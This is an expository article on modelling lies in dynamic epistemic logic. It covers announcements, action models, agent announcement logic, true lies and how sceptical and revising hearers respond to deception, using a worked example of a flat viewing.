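# Strategic deception in epistemic logic: how a speaker can exploit a hearer's trust

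## How logic represents beliefs, announcements and private messages

Epistemic logic studies what agents know and believe about the world and about one another. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka founded the field with a 1962 book. Dynamic epistemic logic, a later extension, adds operations that model how these beliefs change when a message arrives. This framework is well suited to deception because a deceiver picks a message for its effect on a particular hearer, and that effect depends on what the hearer already believes, including about the deceiver.

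Suppose Ben wants to rent a flat and has heard that the viewing is at the weekend, but not on which day. He asks his colleague Anna, who knows the letting agent. The viewing is on Saturday, but Anna wants the flat for herself, so she tells him it is on Sunday. Ben puts Sunday in his diary. If he had known that Anna wanted the flat too, he would have rung the agent.

The lie works because Ben has no firm view about the day, believes that Anna knows it, and believes that she wants him to get the flat. The first two conditions would not be enough without the third. Anna believes that the viewing is on Saturday (otherwise she would be guessing or mistaken, not lying). She also believes that Ben takes her to be on his side, so she expects him to accept a bare assertion. The letter a stands for the speaker, Anna, and b for the hearer, Ben. Ben's *goal belief* is what he believes about Anna's aims.

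### Worlds, arrows and belief

An epistemic model consists of a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world; a set of arrows for each agent; and a valuation, which lists the basic facts that hold in each world. An arrow for agent b from world s to world t means that, if s were actual, b would consider t possible. The formula B_b φ, "b believes φ", is true at s exactly when φ is true at every world that b's arrows reach from s. If φ is true at some of those worlds and false at others, b is uncertain about φ.

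Let p stand for "the viewing is on Saturday". Before Anna speaks, two worlds are enough to describe the day and what each of them believes about it:

```
(a, b loop)   u: p   <---- b ---->   v: not p   (a, b loop)
```

The actual world is u. Anna has only the loops, since she would know the day in either world. Ben has the loops and an arrow in each direction between the two worlds.

To check whether Anna believes that Ben does not believe p, we evaluate B_a ¬B_b p at u. Anna's arrows from u lead only to u, so we need only check ¬B_b p there. Ben's arrows from u lead to u and v, and p is false at v, so B_b p is false at u and ¬B_b p is true. Anna therefore believes that Ben does not believe p. This is a higher-order belief, a belief about a belief, and evaluating it takes only the rule for B, applied twice. The same method shows that Ben believes Anna knows the day, because B_a p holds at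 u, B_a ¬p holds at v, and Ben considers no other worlds possible.

Logicians usually put three conditions on belief. Each corresponds to a property of the arrows.

| Condition | Formula | Requirement on the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (D) | B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ | At least one arrow leaves every world |
| Positive introspection (4) | B_a φ → B_a B_a φ | If arrows lead from s to t and from t to r, one leads from s to r |
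| Negative introspection (5) | ¬B_a φ → B_a ¬B_a φ | If arrows lead from s to t and from s to r, one leads from t to r |

Together with the principle K, that agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs, these conditions make up the system KD45. Whatever an agent knows must also be true, which requires an arrow from every world to itself. Adding these arrows gives the system S5, in which each agent's arrows sort the worlds into groups that the agent cannot tell apart. Beliefs need not be true, so an agent's arrows may all lead away from the actual world, in which case the agent has ruled out the truth. For this reason, van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, bases his logic of lying on belief rather than knowledge.

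The principle K makes the agents ideal reasoners who see every consequence of what they believe, which no real person does. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, defend this idealisation for adversarial settings because someone planning against an opponent does best to assume that the opponent has worked out everything he could. This advice is sound when more reasoning makes the hearer harder to fool, but less sound when the deceiver relies on the hearer to draw the false conclusion himself, since a slow hearer may never reach it.

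### Goals as propositions

The two-world model leaves out the belief that harms Ben, which is that Anna wants to help him. To include it, let g be the proposition "the speaker wants the hearer to succeed", here "Anna wants Ben to get the flat". A basic proposition can stand for any fact, including what Anna wants. Three worlds are now enough to model the case.

| World | Facts | Anna's arrows lead to | Ben's arrows lead to |
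|---|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | p, not g | w | u, v |
| u | p, g | u | u, v |
| v | not p, g | v | u, v |

At w, Ben believes g because g is true at both u and v. His belief is false, which is possible because none of his arrows in the table leads to w. He is still uncertain about p. Anna considers only w possible, and B_b g is true there, so B_a B_b g is true at w as well. The same rule determines what Anna believes about Ben's view of the day and about his view of her motives.

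B_b g can be true while B_a B_b g is false. Suppose Anna has mentioned the flat at lunch and cannot remember whether Ben was at the table. The model then needs another world with the same facts as w, connected to w by Anna's arrows, in which all of Ben's arrows lead to worlds where g is false. At w Ben still trusts Anna, but she no longer believes that he does. Her lie would succeed, but she has no grounds for counting on it, and a cautious liar might keep quiet or first try to find out what he believes.

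The letter g records that Anna wants Ben to succeed, but nothing connects this goal to her conduct, so a world in which she has the goal and lies to him anyway is as admissible as any other. Nor does anything yet connect Ben's belief in g with his readiness to accept what she says. Van Ditmarsch's own treatment represents even less. He starts from the definition of a lie as saying what one believes false with the intention that the hearer believe it, then sets the intention aside and keeps only the speaker's belief that the statement is false.

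### Public announcement

A public announcement is a message that all agents receive and that every agent knows all have received. In the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) sets out, announcing φ deletes every world where φ is false, together with the arrows to and from it. The formula [!φ]ψ means "after the announcement of φ, ψ is true". At a world where φ is true, the formula holds exactly when ψ is true there after the deletion.

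Suppose the letting agent tells Anna and Ben together that the viewing is on Saturday. In the two-world model, this announcement removes world v, so Ben's only remaining arrow is the loop at u. He now believes p, and Anna believes that he does.

Ben does not always end up believing the sentence he has heard. Suppose the letting agent tells him "the viewing is on Saturday and you don't believe it is", which is true when she says it. The message deletes v, so Ben comes to believe p, and the second half of the sentence becomes false. Philosophers call such sentences Moore sentences. They show that adding a message about beliefs to a list of what the hearer believes can give the wrong answer, so anyone predicting the message's effect has to compute the new model.

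This scheme cannot represent Anna's actual lie. She says ¬p, which is false at the actual world, so the announcement would delete that world and leave nowhere to evaluate what Ben believes. The definition avoids this by making [!φ]ψ true for every ψ when φ is false, so it gives no information about the effects of false announcements. Van Ditmarsch shows that redefining the operation for false announcements would not help. If an agent's arrows include a loop at every world, they still do after any worlds are deleted, so an agent whose beliefs are all correct keeps them correct. A successful lie must leave the hearer with no arrow to the actual world. Logicians who model lies therefore often delete arrows and keep the worlds.

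Even a true announcement can make a hearer's beliefs inconsistent. Suppose that, in the three-world model, someone truthfully tells Ben and Anna that Anna does not want Ben to get the flat. Announcing ¬g deletes u and v and leaves only w. All of Ben's arrows led to the deleted worlds, so he now has none. By the rule for B he believes everything, including contradictions, because no world he considers possible makes any formula false. The one piece of news that would have protected him makes his beliefs inconsistent because he trusted Anna completely. Deletion therefore does not preserve consistency (condition D). Models that fix this problem rank worlds by plausibility, so that a hearer can fall back on less plausible worlds when the most plausible ones are deleted.

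The speaker is not represented either. The deletion is the same whether the news comes from Anna, the letting agent or a stranger, so the hearer's opinion of the source cannot affect it.

### Action models and the private update

Public announcement also assumes that everyone hears everything, but deceivers often depend on one person learning something while another believes that nothing has happened. Baltag, Moss and Solecki devised the action model for such cases in the late 1990s. It is built like an epistemic model, with possible events in place of possible worlds. Each event has a precondition, a formula that must be true for the event to occur. Each agent has arrows from an event to the events that the agent would consider possible if it occurred.

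Leave Anna out for the moment and bring in Cara, agent c, who wants the flat as well. Neither she nor Ben knows the day, and each knows that the other doesn't. The model again has worlds u, where p is true, and v, where it is false, but now both agents have every possible arrow between them. The letting agent texts Ben that the viewing is on Saturday, and Cara notices nothing. Two events describe this:

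- Event e, the one that happens, has precondition p. Ben's arrow from e loops back to e. Cara's leads to f.
- Event f, in which nothing happens, has a precondition that is always true. Both agents' arrows loop.

*Product update* combines the model with the events as follows.

1. Pair each world with each event whose precondition is true there. This gives (u, e), (u, f) and (v, f). The pair (v, e) drops out, because nobody can truthfully text "Saturday" in a world where the viewing is on Sunday.
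2. Give an agent an arrow from one pair to another exactly when that agent had an arrow between the two worlds and also has one between the two events.
3. Let each pair keep the facts of its world.
4. Take as actual the pair made of the actual world and the actual event, here (u, e).

| Pair | Is p true? | Ben's arrows lead to | Cara's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u, e), actual | yes | (u, e) | (u, f), (v, f) |
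| (u, f) | yes | (u, f), (v, f) | (u, f), (v, f) |
| (v, f) | no | (u, f), (v, f) | (u, f), (v, f) |

At the actual pair, (u, e), Ben believes p. Cara's arrows lead to the two lower rows, where Ben is uncertain about p, so she wrongly believes that he does not believe p. Ben's only arrow leads back to (u, e), so he believes that she is wrong about him. The two lower rows are the old model, unchanged, and represent the situation Cara thinks she is in.

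Cara's beliefs are the same before and after the text. She believes that Ben is uninformed, which was true before the text and is false after it. A change in one agent's beliefs that the others don't notice is called a private update. Baltag and colleagues describe the same scenario with a coin in a closed box and a visitor who learns, outside the door, that it lies heads up. They remark that the resulting model is harder to draw by hand than it looks. The four steps above produce it mechanically.

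Cara has a false belief because she did not notice the message, not because she does not know what it said. If she had seen Ben reading a message from the letting agent, without seeing what it said, her arrows would have led to two events, one with precondition p and one with precondition ¬p. She would still not know the day, but she would correctly believe that Ben did.

These computations follow a general law: if an event can occur, an agent believes ψ after it exactly when the agent believed beforehand that ψ would hold after each event that he or she would think might be taking place. The actual event affects the agent's beliefs only through the arrows, which represent how it appears to the agent. A deceiver can therefore manipulate how an event appears without changing the facts.

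The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of this kind, in which one agent privately learns p while the others think the message was ¬p. In the flat example, Ben's text reads "Saturday", but somebody has led Cara to conclude that it read "Sunday". She comes to believe that the viewing is on Sunday and that Ben believes so too. The encyclopedia's example has a flaw if belief is to satisfy KD45, because in the model Cara would not have noticed the event she thinks happened. She therefore believes ¬p while believing that she does not believe it, which violates positive introspection. A different choice of arrows in the model avoids this.

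Action models still require the precondition of the actual event to be true at the actual world. They can nevertheless represent deception, because the event the hearer believes occurred may have a different precondition, which need not be true there.

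## The lie as an announcement that is simply believed

A liar says something she believes false and wants the hearer to mistake it for an honest report. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues build their account in *On the Logic of Lying* on this mistake. Their definition of a lie, taken from Augustine, includes the intention to deceive, and they count the deceit as successful if the hearer believes the lie afterwards. They consider only successful lies and ask how these change the hearer's beliefs.

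There is a good case for starting with the lie that is simply believed, because a hearer who suspects nothing reasons from a lie exactly as he would from the truth. The speaker's motives therefore make no difference to what he ends up believing, and even a complete explanation of why he trusted her would still need a description of what he came to believe as a result. Van Ditmarsch adds, from psychology, that people usually believe what they hear, partly because checking for lies takes effort, so a lie is ordinarily believed rather than detected.

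### Deleting arrows instead of worlds

A *believed announcement* of φ deletes every agent's arrows to worlds where φ is false. It leaves the worlds and the facts in them unchanged. An agent b's set of arrows R_b becomes R_b ∩ (S × ⟦φ⟧), where S is the set of worlds and ⟦φ⟧ is the set of worlds where φ is true. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld introduced the operation in 1997 under another name, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues call it a manipulative update.

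Suppose the letting agent, who is not an agent in the model, tells Ben that the viewing is on Sunday. In the two-world model, p ("the viewing is on Saturday") is true at the actual world u. Announcing ¬p deletes the arrows to u. Ben had two arrows from u, one to u itself and one to v, and only the arrow to v is left. He now believes ¬p, although p is still true at u.

Deleting worlds could not have removed Ben's loop at u without also removing u. Van Ditmarsch notes that when the announcement is true, no formula can distinguish the two resulting models at the actual world, so nothing is lost by deleting arrows instead. The same operation therefore covers both true and false announcements, and whether it informs Ben or deceives him depends only on which world is actual.

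### When the liar is in the model

This treatment suits a liar who is outside the model and whose beliefs always match the facts. Van Ditmarsch compares such a speaker to a god when the announcements are true and to the devil when they are false. But Anna's beliefs may be wrong, and Ben has beliefs about them, so the model has to include her.

Logicians usually represent Anna truthfully telling Ben that φ as an outsider's announcement of B_a φ, "Anna believes φ". Treating her lie the same way, as an outsider's false announcement of B_a ¬p, deceives Anna as well as Ben. In the two-world model, B_a ¬p is true only at v, so this announcement deletes every arrow to u. Ben ends up believing that the viewing is on Sunday, as Anna intended. But Anna also accepts the false claim about her own mind, so she loses her loop at u, which was her only arrow from that world. She now believes her own lie,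 and because she already knew the day, her beliefs are inconsistent.

Van Ditmarsch's *agent announcement logic* avoids this by treating speaker and hearer differently. When a announces φ to b:

- a keeps all her arrows;
- b keeps only his arrows to worlds where B_a φ is true.

These changes are the same whether or not a is honest. Only the precondition differs.

| Announcement of φ | What the speaker believes | Precondition |
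|---|---|---|
| Truthful | φ | B_a φ |
| Lying | not φ | B_a ¬φ |
| Bluffing | neither | ¬(B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ) |

When Anna now says "Sunday" at u, Ben keeps only his arrow to v and Anna keeps her loop. She still believes p, and she believes that Ben now believes ¬p. Ben does believe ¬p, and he believes that Anna believes it too.

The preconditions concern what the speaker believes, not what is true. Suppose the letting agent has moved the viewing to Sunday without telling Anna. If Anna says "Sunday", she is lying, although the statement is true. If she says "Saturday", she is truthful but wrong, which is an honest mistake (B_a φ ∧ ¬φ). A speaker who believes all and only the facts cannot tell a true lie, make an honest mistake, or bluff, since bluffing requires uncertainty.

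Statements about one's own beliefs make it harder to distinguish lying from bluffing. If Anna has no idea of the day and says "It's on Sunday", she is bluffing. If she says "I believe it's on Sunday", she is lying, because she knows by introspection that she has no such belief. It is odd that adding "I believe" should turn a bluff into a lie, and van Ditmarsch would rather call both statements bluffs. He treats them alike by putting statements into a standard form.

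### What the hearer has to believe beforehand

The central axiom of the logic describes the effect of a lie on the hearer:

[¡_a φ]B_b ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_b [!_a φ]ψ)

Here [¡_a φ] means "after a lies that φ", and [!_a φ] means "after a truthfully announces φ". The condition B_a ¬φ on the right ensures only that a is in a position to lie. If it holds, b believes ψ after the lie exactly when he believed beforehand that ψ would hold after a truthful announcement of φ. We can therefore predict what Ben will believe after Anna's lie by working out what he would conclude from the same words if she meant them. The matching axiom for the speaker has the lie on both sides, because she knows which kind of announcement she is making.

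Take ψ to be the false statement itself, that the viewing is on Sunday. An announcement does not change the day of the viewing, so the axiom reduces to a condition on what Ben believes before Anna opens her mouth:

B_b (B_a ¬p → ¬p)

Ben must believe that if Anna thinks the viewing is on Sunday, then it is on Sunday. This is a belief about her competence. If he suspects that she may have the wrong day, he will conclude only that she thinks it is on Sunday, and may remain unsure himself. The condition does not mention her honesty because the definition assumes that a hearer never doubts that the speaker believes what she says.

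Van Ditmarsch suggests a similar precondition for a successful lie. The speaker believes that φ is false, the hearer considers φ possible, and the two commonly believe that the speaker has a settled view about φ and the hearer has none. (People commonly believe something if they all believe it, all believe that they all believe it, and so on.) This precondition includes two of the three conditions on which Anna's lie depended, but not Ben's goal belief.

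By applying axioms of this type repeatedly, one can also rewrite any formula about the effects of announcements as a formula about what the agents believe before anyone speaks. A speaker who knows such a hearer's present beliefs, including his higher-order beliefs, can therefore work out the whole effect of lying to him.

### Two lies about numbers

A liar often lacks this information. The consecutive-numbers riddle, which goes back to a 1953 book by the mathematician J. E. Littlewood, shows what can happen then. Anne and Bill (no relation to Anna and Ben) each hear a whispered natural number, which may be 0. Both know that their numbers differ by one. Anne hears 2 and Bill hears 3, so the actual world is the pair (2,3). Anne cannot tell it from (2,1), Bill cannot tell it from (4,3), and further pairs follow in a chain:

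```
(0,1) -- Bill -- (2,1) -- Anne -- (2,3) -- Bill -- (4,3) -- Anne -- (4,5) ...
```

Each link joins two pairs that the named player cannot tell apart.

If both are honest, they can find out each other's numbers by admitting what they don't know. Anne says that she does not know Bill's number. This rules out (0,1), because if she had 0, she would know that he had 1. Bill then says that he does not know Anne's number. This rules out (2,1), because (0,1) is already ruled out, so if he had 1, he would know that she had 2. Anne now knows that Bill has 3 and tells him that she knows his number. If she had 4, she would not know whether he had 3 or 5, so Bill learns that she has 2.

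Suppose that Anne opens with a lie and says, "I know your number." In this chain, her claim would be true only at (0,1). Bill holds 3 and considers only (2,3) and (4,3) possible, so he loses all his arrows and can tell that her claim is false. Because both players know how the numbers were chosen, he can also be sure that Anne is lying and not mistaken. A hearer with only fallible beliefs could not rule out a mistake. Anne could not have foreseen that Bill would detect the lie, because for all she knew, he had 1, and then he would have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0.

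Van Ditmarsch also works out what follows if the rules allow Bill to answer "That's a lie". Bill would have believed Anne if he had 1. She had considered both 1 and 3 possible, so she can now conclude from his answer that he has 3. Although her lie failed, she has learned what she falsely claimed to know.

In the other version, Anne truthfully says "I do not know your number", and Bill then lies by saying "I know your number." Given what Anne said, his claim would be true if he held 1. Anne considers that possible, so she believes him and concludes that he has 1. She then says "I know your number", which is an honest mistake.

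Her mistake lets Bill work out whether she has 2 or 4. If Anne had held 4, she would have known that he had 3 or 5. He could not have known her number with either, so she would have caught him lying. He can therefore infer from her confident reply that she has 2. Bill was lying when he claimed to know her number, but her reaction to the lie has made the claim true.

Strictly, the rule for belief does not justify this last inference on its own. If Anne held 4 and had caught the lie, she would have no arrows left, so by that rule she would believe everything, including "Bill has 3". To exclude this case, one has to read "I know your number" as "there is exactly one number that I believe you have".

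### Lies that come true

Bill's claim came true only after Anne had replied, but other lies come true as soon as the hearer believes them. In *True Lies*, Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018) call φ a true lie if announcing φ when it is false always makes it true. The formula for this is ¬φ → [φ]φ, where [φ] stands for the believed announcement of φ.

One of their examples has the form "q, or you believe q". Suppose somebody tells Ben, "Either the viewing is on Sunday or you believe that it is." The viewing is on Saturday and Ben has no opinion about the day, so both halves are false. Ben believes the statement and knows that he has no opinion, so he concludes that the viewing is on Sunday. His new belief is false, but it makes the second half of the statement true, and therefore the whole statement. A Moore sentence, by contrast, is true until the hearer believes it.

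The example works because Ben considered the statement possible. The simpler lie "you believe q" also qualifies, but only because a hearer who knows that he does not believe q loses all his arrows and then believes everything, including q. Ågotnes and colleagues find lies interesting when they leave the hearer's beliefs consistent.

Lies can also come true because people act on them. In an example that Ågotnes and colleagues adapt from a Chinese folktale, Mei is giving a party and wants her friends Yingtai and Shanbo to come. Each will come only if the other does, and neither intends to. Mei privately tells each of them that the other is coming. This is false when she says it, but both friends believe her and go to the party.

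The formalization uses action models because each friend must hear one lie and miss the other. Mei's lie to Yingtai needs three events: the false statement Mei makes, the true statement Yingtai takes it for, and an event in which nothing happens, which is what Shanbo believes has occurred. After both lies, Yingtai believes that Shanbo is going and that he is unsure whether she is. Shanbo has the corresponding beliefs about her.

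At this stage Mei's statements are still false, because messages change beliefs but not plans. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore add an event that makes "Yingtai is going" true if Yingtai believes that Shanbo is going. A similar event changes Shanbo's plans. These changes of mind also have to be private, because in other circumstances a public one could reveal the reason for it. In the final model both friends go, and each expects the other to be surprised.

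In a conference talk also titled *True Lies*, Ågotnes (2013) gives an example with only one lie. The host falsely tells one friend that the other is coming, so the first friend decides to come. The host then truthfully announces that the first friend is coming, and the second decides to come as well. Both now have correct beliefs about who will be there. The host's second statement would also have been a lie if he had made it at the start.

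A speaker can even invent another agent. Singh, Lodaya and Khemani (2022), in *Changing Agents and Ascribing Beliefs in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, extend action models with agent-update frames, in which an event can add or remove agents, even if only in the view of selected hearers. Their example is the children's book *The Gruffalo*, in which a mouse scares off a fox by making up a monster. The fox takes the event to add an agent who believes that gruffalos eat foxes, while the mouse knows that there is no such agent. Anna could deceive Ben in the same way by inventing a rival who has already offered a larger deposit.

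In this framework, an agent exists at a world if he has at least one arrow there. A hearer who lost all his arrows would therefore count as absent, whereas in agent announcement logic he would count as believing everything. Neither result accurately describes someone who has just heard something he thinks is false.

### Two objections

One objection is that the account leaves out the intention to deceive, which is part of the definition it starts from. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues reply that belief revision theory makes the same abstraction. That theory, which goes back to a 1985 paper by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, describes how people fit new information into their beliefs once they have decided to accept it, but leaves out the decision itself. An earlier draft of the chapter, *On the Logic of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, 2010), sketches a way to include the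 intention. One ranks the worlds by the speaker's preferences and adds the precondition that the hearer believes the falsehood in the worlds the speaker likes best.

The reply is sound but limited. If Ben believes Anna, the logic correctly describes what he will then believe, but it does not help predict whether he will believe her. If Ben thinks Anna wants the flat for herself, g is false at every world he considers possible, but his beliefs about the day and about her knowledge of it can stay the same. When she says "Sunday", he still loses his arrows to the worlds where she believes the day is Saturday, and he ends up believing her, even though his suspicion about the flat would have made him ring the letting agent. Adding the speaker's preferences to the model would not change this, because the rule for cutting the hearer's arrows does not use them.

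Van Ditmarsch concedes the related limitation that his logic cannot formally distinguish a lie Anna tells Ben from an event that nobody caused and that the two of them merely observe differently.

The other objection concerns unbelievable lies. A believed announcement of φ makes b's beliefs inconsistent exactly when he already believes ¬φ, since all his arrows then lead to worlds where φ is false, and the announcement removes them. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove this and take it to vindicate Hannah Arendt, who wrote in 1967 that constant lying in politics destroys people's sense of the difference between truth and falsehood. The parallel is loose, because Arendt was describing people who refuse to believe anything after years of lies, whereas this hearer believes everything after a single contradiction.

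When the speaker is in the model, the condition for a believable lie is slightly different. Ågotnes's definition requires that the hearer consider it possible that the speaker believes what she is saying. Suppose Ben already knows that the viewing is on Saturday, and Anna tells him it is on Sunday. If he thinks she may have the day wrong, he concludes that she is mistaken. If he is certain that she also knows the day, her announcement leaves him with no arrows.

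Van Ditmarsch replies that the inconsistency is in the hearer's beliefs, not in the logic, and that true news can cause it too. The problem is therefore one for the theory of updating in general. This is correct, but the problem matters more for lying than for most other uses of the theory, because people often see through a lie by noticing that it conflicts with what they already believe. When Bill catches Anne lying, all his beliefs collapse in the model. He then can't work out why she lied or what her lie reveals about her number, and van Ditmarsch's analysis of the game stops there unless Bill's protest counts as a move. Van Ditmarsch therefore also describes hearers who reject an unbelievable announcement and hearers who give up old beliefs to accommodate it.

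## Hearers who reject or revise

Suppose Ben has already rung the letting agent and believes the viewing is on Saturday. Anna then tells him it is on Sunday. In agent announcement logic, he would lose all his arrows and so believe everything. A real person would probably ignore her instead, or decide that his own information was out of date. Logicians have modelled both reactions, and each gives a deceiver a different opportunity.

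### The sceptical hearer

A sceptical hearer accepts an announcement only if it is consistent with what he already believes. Steiner proposed this rule in 2006, and van Ditmarsch turns it into an action model with three events. The simplest version has an outside speaker and one hearer. Let φ be the statement "the viewing is on Sunday".

| Event | Precondition | Ben's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|
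| φ is true and believable | φ ∧ ¬B_b ¬φ | this same event |
| φ is false and believable | ¬φ ∧ ¬B_b ¬φ | the true and believable event |
| φ is unbelievable | B_b ¬φ | this same event |

In the first two events Ben considers φ possible. Whichever occurs, he takes it to be the first, so he comes to believe φ as a credulous hearer would. He always has an arrow left, because at least one of his arrows already led to a world where φ is true.

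The third event applies whenever Ben already believes ¬φ, and it leaves his beliefs unchanged. If he believes ¬φ at the actual world, then by introspection he also believes it at every world he considers possible. Product update therefore pairs each of those worlds with the third event. Ben's only arrow from that event loops back to it, so the update keeps all his arrows between those worlds. The precondition does not depend on whether φ is true, so he discards a true report in the same way as a lie.

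### What a rejected announcement reveals

The third event can occur only if Ben believes ¬φ, so anyone who sees him reject the announcement learns that he believes ¬φ. Anna could therefore lie to find out what Ben believes. If he laughs when she says "Sunday", she knows that somebody has told him the day.

Steiner illustrates rejection with a phone call. The caller says something you don't want to believe, so you shout that the line is bad and hang up. On Steiner's account, both of you then know that you heard the message and did not accept it. Van Ditmarsch objects that the caller cannot tell this from a case in which you would have believed the message.

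When he adds the speaker to the model, he therefore gives her six events: a truthful, a lying and a bluffing announcement, each in a believable and an unbelievable version. She knows which of the three announcements she is making, but she cannot tell from the event whether the hearer accepts it. After lying, she believes ψ only if she believed beforehand that ψ would hold both if the lie worked and if it failed. A hearer who rejects the announcement leaves open whether she was lying, bluffing or mistaken.

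This helps with the numbers riddle, where Bill's beliefs collapsed when Anne, holding 2, falsely claimed to know his number. A sceptical Bill still thinks that she has 2 or 4, but he can now reason about the lie. If Anne had 4, she would know that he had 3 or 5 and would not believe her in either case. If she had 2, she would think that he might have 1, in which case he would believe her. So she probably has 2. Van Ditmarsch offers this inference only informally, with good reason, because it assumes that Anne would not bother with a lie she knew would fail, and the logic does not represent her goals.

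With several hearers, one may accept what another rejects. Two hearers already require seven events, and a hearer who rejects the announcement may still change his mind about the other. Li and van Eijck (2022), in *Public Announcements, Public Lies and Recoveries*, give an axiom that covers this. If [φ] means "after a sceptical audience hears φ", then

[φ]B_b ψ ↔ (B_b ¬φ → B_b [φ]ψ) ∧ (¬B_b ¬φ → B_b (φ → [φ]ψ))

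The first half describes rejection. If ψ is a plain fact, the announcement cannot change it, so b believes ψ afterwards if and only if he believed it before. If ψ is "Cara believes that the viewing is on Sunday", the announcement may make ψ true, so Ben may reject the news himself and still conclude that Cara has been deceived by it.

### Why true news can ruin a deceived hearer

Rejecting what contradicts one's beliefs is a good policy for a hearer whose beliefs are true, but it leads a deceived hearer to reject true statements that would correct their false beliefs. Plain product update cannot solve this problem.

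Cara did not notice the letting agent's text to Ben and still believes that he doesn't know the day. Suppose Ben now tells her, truthfully, "I know it's on Saturday." Ben does not know the day at either of the worlds Cara considers possible, so his message rules out both, and she loses all her arrows instead of learning the day. Smets gives the same example in *Dynamic Epistemic and Doxastic Logics*, with a coin that one player has secretly looked at.

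This happens because product update can remove worlds that an agent considers possible but cannot restore them. An agent who has wrongly ruled out the actual world cannot return to it, and if new information rules out the remaining worlds, the agent is left with none. The sceptical rule prevents this collapse by making Cara reject the new information, even though it is true.

### Plausibility and revision

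A hearer who revises beliefs needs other possibilities to consider. In a plausibility model, each agent sorts the worlds into groups, as in S5, and ranks the worlds within each group from most to least plausible. The agent knows φ if φ is true throughout the group that contains the actual world, and believes φ if it is true in the most plausible worlds of that group. Belief defined this way satisfies KD45. The less plausible worlds do not affect what the agent believes now, but they remain available for revision.

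The ranking also determines *conditional beliefs*. B_b^φ ψ means that ψ is true in the most plausible of the worlds where φ is true. Smets describes such beliefs as contingency plans: if b finds out that φ was the case, he will believe that ψ was. The past tense matters because a message can change the beliefs it is about. To find out what b will believe after the message, including about beliefs, we need a rule for reordering the worlds. There are two common ones:

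- *Radical upgrade* moves all φ-worlds above all other worlds and otherwise keeps the old order.
- *Conservative upgrade* moves only the most plausible φ-worlds to the top and leaves the rest where they were.

For Smets, the choice between them depends on how far the hearer trusts the source. Her example is Professor Winestein, who feels like a genius. He knows he is either a genius or drunk, and since he doesn't feel drunk, he believes he is a sober genius. If he had to accept that he was drunk, he would attribute the feeling to alcohol. In fact he is both drunk and a genius. A friend now tells him that he is drunk.

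| | Most plausible | Next | Least plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | sober genius | drunk, no genius | drunk genius (actual) |
| After radical upgrade | drunk, no genius | drunk genius | sober genius |
| After conservative upgrade | drunk, no genius | sober genius | drunk genius |

Under either policy, Winestein now believes that he is drunk and not a genius. The friend's statement was true, but it led him to give up a true belief.

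The two policies lead to different beliefs when somebody then tells him, also truthfully, that he is a genius. After the radical upgrade, the best remaining world is the actual one, and all his beliefs are true. After the conservative upgrade, he goes back to thinking that he is sober. The second speaker has talked him out of a true belief with a true statement about something else. To do this deliberately, she would have to know how he ranks the worlds, not just what he believes, since his beliefs before she spoke were the same under both policies.

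A revising hearer does not accept φ if it is false throughout his group of worlds, because he has no φ-world to promote. Bill is in this position when Anne claims to know his number. Van Ditmarsch finds that a revising Bill then ends up with the same beliefs as a sceptical one.

### One lie, three hearers

The difference between the hearers is clearest when they hear the same lie. Ben correctly believes that the viewing is on Saturday, and Anna tells him that it is on Sunday. The viewing is on Saturday in world u and on Sunday in world v. Ben considers u more plausible than v, so his belief arrows from both worlds lead to u. Anna knows the day of the viewing in both worlds.

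A credulous Ben loses all his arrows, since none led to v. A sceptical Ben finds the announcement unbelievable, so he keeps his arrows to u. A revising Ben ranks v as more plausible than u and believes that the viewing is on Sunday.

The letting agent now exposes the lie by saying the viewing is on Saturday. This does not help the credulous Ben, because announcements do not create arrows. The sceptical Ben has nothing to recover from. The revising Ben moves u back to the top and recovers completely.

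The sceptic does best in this case, but only because he heard the truth first. If Ben starts with no opinion about the day, as in the original story, the outcome is different.

| Hearer | Ben believed Saturday: after Anna's lie | After the letting agent's correction | Ben had no opinion: after Anna's lie | After the letting agent's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | believes everything | believes everything | Sunday | believes everything |
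| Sceptical | Saturday | Saturday | Sunday | Sunday |
| Revising | Sunday | Saturday | Sunday | Saturday |

A sceptic with no opinion accepts Anna's lie because it is consistent with his beliefs. He then rejects the correction, which contradicts what he now believes. Telling him that Anna thinks the viewing is on Saturday would not help either, because she believes it is on Sunday in the only world he now considers possible. To deceive a sceptic, Anna has to reach him before anyone who knows the truth does.

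To deceive a revising hearer, she has to speak last. If the letting agent corrects her on Thursday, she can repeat the lie on Friday, and Ben will believe her again. Van Ditmarsch mentions a film, *The Invention of Lying*, in which the only man able to lie asserts something, then denies it, then asserts it again, and his listeners believe him each time. Van Ditmarsch presents them as credulous, but they behave more like revising hearers, because they drop each belief when he contradicts it. A bank clerk in the film also takes the man's word for his balance over the figure on her screen.

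### Recovering from a lie that has taken hold

A sceptic who has accepted a lie cannot tell from his own beliefs that anything is wrong, because they are consistent and he is certain of them. Li and van Eijck observe that recovery therefore has to start from the results of acting on false beliefs, since those results depend on the world. Ben turns up on Sunday and finds the door locked and nobody there, though by then Anna may have the flat. If Ben also applied the sceptical rule to what he sees, he would have to reject the locked door too, so the rule is plausible only for testimony.

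Li and van Eijck show that announcing the negation of an accepted lie does not undo it, for the reason in the table. Their remedy is a recovery operation that makes the audience consider the excluded possibility again, followed by a truthful announcement that settles the question. Announcements only delete arrows, so the recovery operation has to add some. It can do this because the worlds the hearer has excluded are still in the model. Li and van Eijck group the worlds from which his arrows lead to the same worlds, and call this group his knowledge-cell. Lies and recoveries can change where the arrows lead within the cell, but not which worlds belong to it.

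People often raise a doubt before making a claim, as the letting agent might by telling Ben that people often mix up the days of viewings and then saying that his is on Saturday. A liar can do the same. If Ben firmly believes that the viewing is on Saturday, he will reject Anna's lie that it is on Sunday. But if she first gets him to accept that the agent may have moved it, he can believe the same lie. Li and van Eijck call this two-step lying, and it can overturn true convictions that a simple lie leaves intact. Hearing the truth first therefore protects a sceptic's beliefs only against speakers who cannot raise a doubt.

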